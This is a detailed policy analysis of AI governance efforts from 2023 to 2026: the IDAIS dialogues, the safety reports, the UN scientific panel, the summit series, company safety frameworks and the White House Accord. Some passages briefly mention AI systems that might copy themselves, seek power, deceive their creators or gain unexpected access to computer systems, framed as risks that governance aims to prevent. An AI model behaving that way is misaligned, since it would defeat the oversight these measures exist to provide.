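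In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe, and strong public support for it. These conditions have the same weakness as the "broad societal consensus" that the organisers of the 2015 gene-editing summit asked for, because nobody has the job of deciding when they are met.

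The warning about an arms race in autonomous weapons has come closest to being taken up in treaty negotiations. According to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials called on states in September 2026 to begin negotiating a binding agreement that November. They spoke at a forum in New York that the institute sponsored with six governments and several international bodies. The 2017 principles deserve little of the credit, because governments had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

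| Text | What it asked for | What the signatories gave up | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists' letter and statement, 1974–1975 | Postponement of named experiments and containment for the rest | Their own experiments, for a time | NIH copied the letter's wording and wrote binding conditions for its grants |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Pursuit of 23 general aims | Nothing specific | California's legislature endorsed them |
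| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing, in most cases | Members of the European Parliament cited it when they called for a summit |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Higher priority for the risk | Nothing | The president of the European Commission quoted it |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | International agreement by the end of 2026 | Nothing | The UN Secretary-General listed red lines among his priorities in July 2026, though not necessarily because of the call |
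| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban until two conditions are met | Nothing, in most cases | No government has imposed the ban |

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have given Chinese and American scientists a place to talk since October 2023, when the first meeting took place near Oxford. The group met in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September, and IDAIS lists another meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. The participants are unusually senior. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the signatories of the Beijing and Venice statements included Hinton and Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

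In Beijing the scientists agreed on red lines against developing AI systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice they worked out how governments might enforce such limits. Gardels reprints the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

The scientists' main proposal is that developers should have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross a red line. For example, suppose a company's tests find that a new model can carry out most of the steps needed to copy itself onto other computers. The model has passed what the scientists call an early-warning threshold, though it has not crossed the red line. The company would then have to submit a safety case, a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that the probability of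 harm is low. The government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trained the model further or released it. A less capable model would need only limited testing.

The scheme matches precautions to estimated danger, as the rules of 1975 did. But the Venice group acknowledged that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. It therefore asked governments, companies and philanthropists to set up research funds that would eventually equal a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. The funds would also pay for methods of checking other countries' compliance, including devices built into AI chips. Finally, the group wanted an international body where national safety authorities could agree on minimum measures, such as a register of models.

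Gardels compares the dialogues with Pugwash, which he credits with contributing to five sets of treaties and conventions. That is more than the evidence supports. He also co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. The comparison is still useful, because the ABM case suggests looking at whether participants change their minds and whether they can reach their leaders.

The AI scientists have some access to officials. During the Beijing meeting they briefed senior members of the Chinese government, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, took part in the dialogues. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined them in Venice. However, nobody has published evidence that a participant changed a leader's mind. The participants may not have changed each other's minds either, because people who accept an invitation to discuss extreme risks from AI are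 likely to be worried about them already.

There are few signs that governments adopted the scientists' proposals. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) as enacted on 8 September 2024, but only the scientists had agreed to it. The network of AI safety institutes that several governments formed looks a little like the international body the Venice group wanted, but they had announced it in May 2024, four months before the Venice meeting, and China was not a founding member. AI companies also had some influence on the scientists, who wrote that their early-warning thresholds built on policies the companies had already adopted voluntarily.

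It may be too soon to judge the dialogues. Eight years passed between the Pugwash discussion of missile defence in Udaipur and the ABM Treaty, and IDAIS is only three years old. But American officials in the 1960s were already asking the Soviet Union for limits on missile defence. Neither Washington nor Beijing is now proposing comparable limits on AI to the other.

### The International AI Safety Report

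The governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 commissioned a review of the science, and Bengio became its chair. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, with contributions from over 100 experts (International AI Safety Report, 2026). The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

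*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but that the authors had full discretion over the content. The nominees can comment on drafts and record dissent. In 2024 the Irish representative complained that the tone of the interim report was too negative.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) described that interim report as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks, but found several limitations. The report covered only general-purpose AI, and only its risks, although many governments care at least as much about the benefits. The few dozen participating countries were mostly rich. The report could draw only on published sources, which excluded much of what companies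 know about their newest systems. But its writers did not have to wait for peer review, so they could keep up with a field in which important results often appear outside journals.

There is some evidence that legislators have used the report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion in which policy specialists said that the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw on the report. SB 53 is a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Some participants also said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law.

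The Californian claim concerns a specific law, SB 53, but a different group of experts probably had more effect on it. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of academics to advise him on an alternative. They reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 three months later. Since legislators had already passed the stricter bill, the international report cannot have given them the idea of regulating AI, though it may have helped them decide which incidents to include in SB 53. The Chinese claim is weaker evidence, because the discussion was anonymous and the summary does not name the laws.

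### The United Nations panel

The Bletchley process left out most of the world's governments. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel open to experts from every region and a global dialogue on AI open to all states. Governments promised both that September in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created them without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN thus adopted both of the advisory body's proposals within about a year, although von der Leyen and others had already suggested something like the panel.

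The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's membership at 40 people, who serve for three years as individuals. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They must produce a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may not cover military uses of AI.

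More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 seats. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the list, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States asked for the recorded vote and, with Paraguay, voted against. The US representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

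The Inquirer reported that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. But 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The American opposition matters more than the lopsided result suggests, because by the panel's figures the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, while China has about 15%.

In March the members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. They wrote a preliminary report in about a month and a half and published it on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI was improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it, and that no reliable methods existed for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also described an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to act but may not get it until it is too late. Ressa said that 40 people from such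 different backgrounds could agree only on a minimum, which she called "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wanted more than that minimum. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they pointed out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its members had published a "broad consensus" without saying where they differed. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and it had not published the members' declarations of interest. Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so this criticism came from a supporter of the idea.

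Oweke noted in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members had their main jobs at big American technology companies. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this shows that anyone distorted the findings, and Tucker and colleagues said they were not alleging capture. But the panel depends on being trusted because it has no power to give orders.

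### Whether governments must respond

Unlike the US health secretary, who had to respond to the National Commission, no government has to respond to either panel. The UN panel's co-chairs present their report to the dialogue and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year, but member states do not have to act on what they hear.

The panel's preliminary report also makes no recommendations for governments to accept or reject. At the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, journalists repeatedly asked the co-chairs what governments should do. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and undermine its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy, and that the prescribing would happen in Geneva the following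 week.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the UN's scientific panel on AI presented its findings on the first day. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) welcomed it as the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI. But the dialogue has no power to make rules, and its formal product is a summary by two co-chairs. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed six results for the first two dialogues, including a shared framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Some of the specialists whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the Geneva meeting as a real opportunity for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

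Governments that dislike a recommendation can use it to dismiss the evidence behind it, which is a good reason to keep scientists out of policy disputes. But the Warnock committee and the National Commission influenced the law largely by giving officials specific text to adopt. The UN has separated the evidence from the proposals but has not given any comparable body the job of writing the proposals.

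Governments may also take from the panel mainly what they already wanted. Before the Geneva meeting, individuals and organisations sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China's representative had already asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue. The preliminary report covers both subjects, so a government can cite it to support new computing centres and ignore what it says about losing control of AI.

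The next opportunity for a formal decision is in 2027. The panel will present its next annual report to a second dialogue in New York that May, and the dialogue's co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue should continue, so the panel's future depends on the governments it is supposed to inform.

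### Lessons from the climate panel

Most proposals for an AI panel start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988. Its scientists review published research in three working groups, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The process is slow, and critics say it sometimes softens the conclusions. But a government that has approved a sentence about rising temperatures cannot easily reject it in a later negotiation.

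In 2024 Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once, so they proposed two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments deeply involved, as they are in the IPCC. A separate group of independent scientists would report every year on the risks of the most advanced systems.

The UN did almost the reverse, setting up a panel that is independent of governments and reports every year, much like the group Bengio was already leading. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts, and that richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), had suggested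 a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report and could add comments but not rewrite it.

The case for speed is strong. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At the faster rate, the length would grow in one year by a factor of

2^(12/4) = 8.

At the slower rate, it would still more than triple. An IPCC report takes five to seven years, so a panel that worked at that pace would describe systems that nobody used any more. The faster schedule means that no government has endorsed the findings.

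The agreement of two independent panels is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The specialists in Tanner and colleagues' summary thought that views of AI risk were converging, partly because of the two panels' reports. Bengio also spoke at the 2017 Asilomar meeting, signed both of the 2023 letters and takes part in IDAIS. He and his colleagues fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community quite well, since they share beliefs about the dangers and a broad policy project. These bodies therefore agree partly because the same people take part in several of them.

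Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should find out what scientists as a whole believe. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best available summary of the evidence, but thinks that summarising evidence does not establish scientific consensus. NeurIPS could copy the IPCC's practices of publishing dissent and attaching standard terms to ranges of probability, so that "likely" means the same thing throughout. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in 2024, so it could consult far more researchers than any panel. It also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, but Bommasani believes it can manage this with rules on conflicts of interest.

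None of these designs would solve the problem that much of the latest evidence about what AI systems can do, and how people use them, belongs to the companies that build them. Climate scientists have less of this problem, because anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air without relying on oil companies for data. The National Commission could demand information from any federal agency, but neither AI panel can demand it from a company.

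## AI summits of governments and companies

Unlike the two scientific panels on AI, the AI summits include companies. Since November 2023, government leaders and the heads of leading AI companies have met at Bletchley Park in England, and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments signed a declaration each time. Companies also made promises, most importantly in Seoul, where 16 of them agreed to publish rules for handling severe risks from their models.

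### How the series works

The government that hosts a summit chooses its theme, invites the participants and organises the event with its own staff. Its officials negotiate a declaration with other governments and ask companies for voluntary commitments. Another government hosts the next summit. The series has no treaty, fixed membership or permanent secretariat, so nobody has the job of checking whether earlier signatories kept their promises. Outside researchers and campaign groups have done most of the checking.

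The host therefore has a lot of influence. Britain devoted the Bletchley summit mainly to the dangers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the best existing ones. France added subjects such as jobs, culture and energy, and India concentrated on putting AI to use. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) says the early summits benefited from their hosts' expertise in AI safety, which later hosts might lack.

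### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The summit's main diplomatic achievement was that both the United States and China signed. The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and agreed that the companies building them had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. But they set no limits on those companies and expected each country to develop its own policies.

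Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the meeting. Four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report from late April 2024 that three of the four still had not given Britain's institute this access almost six months later.

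South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024), names ten countries and the European Union, but not China. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed on a longer statement. China took part in the discussions but did not sign it.

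The companies' promises in Seoul were more specific than the governments'. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. The framework would explain how the company would test its most capable models for severe risks and what it would do if it found them. Each company would set the level at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

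OpenAI's framework shows how such a document is meant to work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reproduces the framework's main thresholds. OpenAI tests, among other things, how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could enable a person with only basic training to create a known biological threat, and OpenAI should not release such a model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, it would be "Critical", and OpenAI would need safeguards even during development.

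### Paris and New Delhi

The French government broadened the agenda at the Paris summit in February 2025. China signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain, two of the countries that had started the series, did not. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Other counts are higher, such as the 64 in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, perhaps because some governments joined late.

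The American and British governments had different reasons. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, warned in his Paris speech against regulating AI too heavily. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance.

Most of the new projects in Paris had little to do with severe risks. Governments launched a platform for AI in the public interest and planned a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) announced a coalition of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, to reduce AI's environmental impact. The deadline for the Seoul frameworks had arrived, but the governments only noted the companies' earlier commitments in the Paris statement and didn't mention who had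 met them.

India's summit declaration attracted far more signatures in February 2026. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the Indian ministry's later total of 91, which adds Costa Rica and Guatemala and brings the number of countries to 89. The United States, China and Britain all signed, as did Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

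Governments with so little in common could sign the declaration because it required almost nothing of them. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times, and the signatories mostly "take note" of new projects, such as a charter on wider access to AI and a collection of tools for making it trustworthy. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, points out that the declaration did not mention frontier AI. The American delegation openly rejected global governance of AI at the summit, but it could still endorse the declaration, which created no governing body.

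The companies also promised less than they had in Seoul. In New Delhi they agreed to share anonymous information about how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. Both steps are useful, but a company could take them and still release a dangerous model.

| Summit | Signatories of the main declaration | Notable absences | Main company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | No country at the summit | Access for government testers before release |
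| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | Frontier safety frameworks by the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States and Britain | Cooperation on AI's environmental impact |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None of the leading AI powers | Information on use, and tests in more languages |

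### How many companies kept the Seoul promise

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a frontier safety framework. Most of the 12 did so before or during the Paris summit. IBM and Samsung had published documents that covered only part of what they had promised, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu.ai, had published no qualifying framework.

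Three of the 12 companies do not show much about the effect of the promise, because they already had a framework when they made it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul summit. Of the 17 companies that still had to write one, nine did:

9 ÷ 17 = 53%.

Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. METR compared what the frameworks contained, and even fewer companies had included the most important elements.

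| What the company had done by December 2025 | Number of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Stated conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Stated conditions for halting development | 8 |

All 20 had promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below an intolerable level, but only eight had published conditions for stopping. At the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, had similarly found that most of the original 16 had not fully met the commitment. These included Meta, which had published a framework, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had published a draft.

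The nine new frameworks are still the best evidence that the summits affected companies. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 all published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit, and this timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Some would probably have written a framework eventually, since their competitors had them and legislators were starting to ask for them, but several might not have written one in 2025.

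Every company on METR's list had also signed the Seoul commitments. This fits the view that the commitments led companies to write their frameworks, but it is weaker evidence than the timing, because companies that already planned to write a framework had less reason to refuse to sign.

### Whether the frameworks are any good

In December 2025, researchers scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

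These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI. But the researchers also calculated that a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a typical company could improve a great deal without new science.

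The content of Cohere's framework helps explain its low score. It concentrates on harms such as malicious software, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, while most of the others also cover weapons of mass destruction or AI systems that speed up AI research. A simple tally would count both kinds as frameworks. More generally, the researchers complained that many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

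In July 2023, four months before Bletchley, President Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The companies agreed, among other things, to have people test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks, develop ways to mark AI-generated content and protect their models from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

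Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, since a company may keep good security measures secret to avoid helping thieves.

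The percentages in the two studies are not comparable, because Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had kept their promises, while the study of the frameworks compared company documents with good practice in other industries. But in both studies, companies that had accepted the same text differed widely. This suggests that signing a text is a poor guide to how a company will behave, and that its management and incentives matter more.

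Neither study measured how safe the models were. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged companies more broadly, with outside reviewers grading their practices in six areas. Anthropic again came first, while Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. Mistral and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, and xAI had also published a framework, but DeepSeek had not signed. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, so companies may dispute its standards, but its ranking matches the study of the frameworks on who is at the top.

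Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Anthropic's policy went through four new versions between February and May 2026, according to an index kept by METR. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes so quickly, and the biologists of 1975 also expected to change their containment rules. But NIH had to approve changes to its guidelines, while an AI company decides for itself whether a new version strengthens or weakens its policy.

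### The AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first in November 2023, according to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament on the Bletchley summit. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues list the British and American institutes among the early achievements of the summit series, though the Bletchley summit deserves only part of the credit for either.

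In April 2023, before it announced the summit, the British government announced £100 million for an expert taskforce on advanced AI. That taskforce became the institute. The summit gave ministers a reason to make it permanent and to announce the decision in front of foreign leaders. They might have made it permanent without a summit, though probably later.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley meeting began. He had already told the Commerce Department to develop standards for testing AI. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute, part of that department, while she was in Britain for the summit. The timing suggests that the summit influenced when and how the government announced the institute, but it had decided to do the underlying work for domestic reasons.

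The evidence that the summits mattered is stronger for the international network of institutes. In Seoul, the ten governments and the European Union that signed the declaration agreed to connect their institutes, and officials held the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. Japan, South Korea, Canada and several other countries set up institutes in the year after Bletchley. As far as is known, none had been publicly planning one before the British and American announcements. Some governments may simply have copied Britain and the United States, but they at least learned what to copy at the summits and had a network to join as a result.

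An institute can test a company's model only if the company gives it access or is legally required to. The trouble Britain's institute had getting access in early 2024 therefore matters more than its budget. Access has since improved in the United States. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May 2026 three companies agreed to share early versions of their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US institute. But participation was still voluntary.

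### From company frameworks to law

California and the European Union have both made frontier safety frameworks a legal requirement or something close to one. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers choose their own thresholds, but breaking their own published rules now violates state law and can bring fines of up to $1 million.

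The European Union's version is part of a code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, or show this another way. Companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If the model had already reached every tier, the tiers would give the company no warning of what comes next.

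Velasco, Martinet and colleagues write that the European code built on commitments from the earlier summits. This is plausible, since the code's drafters worked in the year after the Seoul summit and used much the same structure as the commitments. But the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act already required safety measures for the most capable models. The summits could have affected the code's wording but not the decision to regulate.

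California's case is similar. The stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required written safety protocols, and its sponsor introduced it that February, three months before the Seoul summit. METR had proposed company frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted one two months before the first summit, so neither California nor the companies needed a summit to come up with the idea.

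Seoul made the practice more common. When California's legislators returned to the subject in 2025, most of the large American developers had already published the kind of document that SB 53 would require, so they could not easily argue that publishing one was impossible or would ruin them. Anthropic supported the bill. Britain's voluntary licensing body for embryo research had a similar effect in the 1980s. In both cases a voluntary rule made a law easier to pass, though legislators had already shown interest in passing one.

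### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the document was one page long and that Trump called it "morally binding".

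The companies agreed to four layers of protection: controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, treated it as evidence that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety.

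The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. The White House statement, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives each company until 31 December 2026 to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls to detect models that gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

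As of 6 December neither deadline had arrived. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges were still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Since the minimum standards are internal, the companies could keep the promise with six different sets of rules, some much weaker than others.

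This is still more definite than most earlier company promises. All six companies already had frontier safety frameworks, and METR found that every framework provided in some way for internal or outside oversight, but often only as an intention. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor and who it is, but they will learn little about safety from the answer unless the auditor can see the models and publish its findings.

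The summits probably did not cause the accord. Basu describes it as Washington's response to an alarming series of AI safety failures, and the administration had rejected global AI governance only seven months earlier in New Delhi. The administration had also been developing its own voluntary scheme for vetting models before release. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that officials would share the details only with companies that might take part. The accord improved on that scheme in this respect, because outsiders cannot check whether anyone follows rules they are not allowed to read.

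### Whether the series should remain informal

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues assessed the series favourably in a memo in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. They considered it a strength that governments had met regularly without a formal structure. Each meeting set a date by which officials and companies had to have something to show, and the presence of heads of government made company executives take safety more seriously. They also credited the summits with strengthening the position of safety teams inside companies.

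The history of the Seoul frameworks supports the point about deadlines. Informality also has a diplomatic advantage, because a government that would refuse to join a new international organisation may still attend a meeting, as the United States did in New Delhi. The claim about safety teams has less public evidence behind it. Some of the memo's information came from a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, who had reasons to think well of those summits. Bengio, one of the memo's many authors, chairs the report that the first summit commissioned.

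By July 2026 a group that included several of the same people was more critical. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) concluded that informal structures, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat were limiting the series' long-term effect on policy. They acknowledged that the summits had grown and now involved more of the world, but worried that this growth was taking away from continuous work on the most advanced systems.

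The two assessments are compatible if informality helps governments make promises quickly but makes it harder to ensure that anyone keeps them. The 2025 memo had already recommended a more durable structure. A small permanent staff would work with officials from the host country, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together. One track would cover the governance of advanced AI, with a limited group of countries and companies, and another would cover broader public benefits and be open to many more. Technical meetings between the annual summits would check progress on earlier commitments.

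A secretariat could tell leaders at every summit which companies have published a framework and what is in it. This would take few resources, since METR, a small organisation, has already collected that information. Agreeing on who belongs in the smaller group would be harder. A track limited to countries with advanced AI would leave out most of the governments that signed in New Delhi, many of which came because the summits had broadened beyond the dangers of models built elsewhere. A secretariat also could not force a company to publish a framework or persuade a government to sign a stronger text.

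Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and governments have announced hosts through 2028. Swiss officials signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and IAPS suggests that a country known for building consensus could have more influence on AI governance than its size implies. The second UN dialogue on AI will take place about a month earlier, with many of the same governments. This could make a general declaration in Geneva redundant, but it also gives the Swiss a reason to return to frontier AI and to ask the eight companies that lacked a complete framework in December 2025 what has happened since.

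## How long the influence lasted and what sustained it

Most of the safety frameworks that AI companies promised in Seoul are less than two years old, while some of the rules earlier councils inspired have been in force for decades. A stronger institutional basis, such as a statute or a treaty, has not always made a result last longer. The US Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but the treaty ended in 2002 after less than thirty years. The conditions NIH attached to its grants in 1976 are still in force, though in a very different form.

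### The NIH guidelines and their committee

NIH could loosen its guidelines almost as easily as it had issued them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces the changes. In December 1978 NIH issued a milder version with a procedure for further revision. NIH would publish each proposed change at least 30 days before its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) discussed it in public, and the director would then decide. NIH also appointed 14 new members to the committee, six of them non-biologists.

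The largest changes concerned K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that scientists used in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment required for some K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify only their own institution's biosafety committee. In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 from the guidelines. A biologist studying chicken genes, who in 1976 had needed a high-containment laboratory and a weakened host, could now use an ordinary laboratory.

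In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed going further and turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, and its chair, Susan Gottesman, drafted a simpler set of rules that would still bind institutions with NIH funding. The RAC chose her version in February 1982 by 17 to 3. NIH therefore kept its power to impose conditions even as it dropped most of the original ones, and later applied that power to techniques that did not exist in 1975.

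The committee itself was less durable. In the 1980s it began to review proposals to put recombinant DNA into patients, but the FDA had the legal authority to approve such trials. In July 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval to the FDA. After objections, NIH kept the committee but gave up its own power to approve trials. NIH cut back the reviews again in 2016, and in April 2019 it ended the committee's work on both gene therapy and biosafety. It renamed the committee NExTRAC and asked it to discuss new biotechnologies in general.

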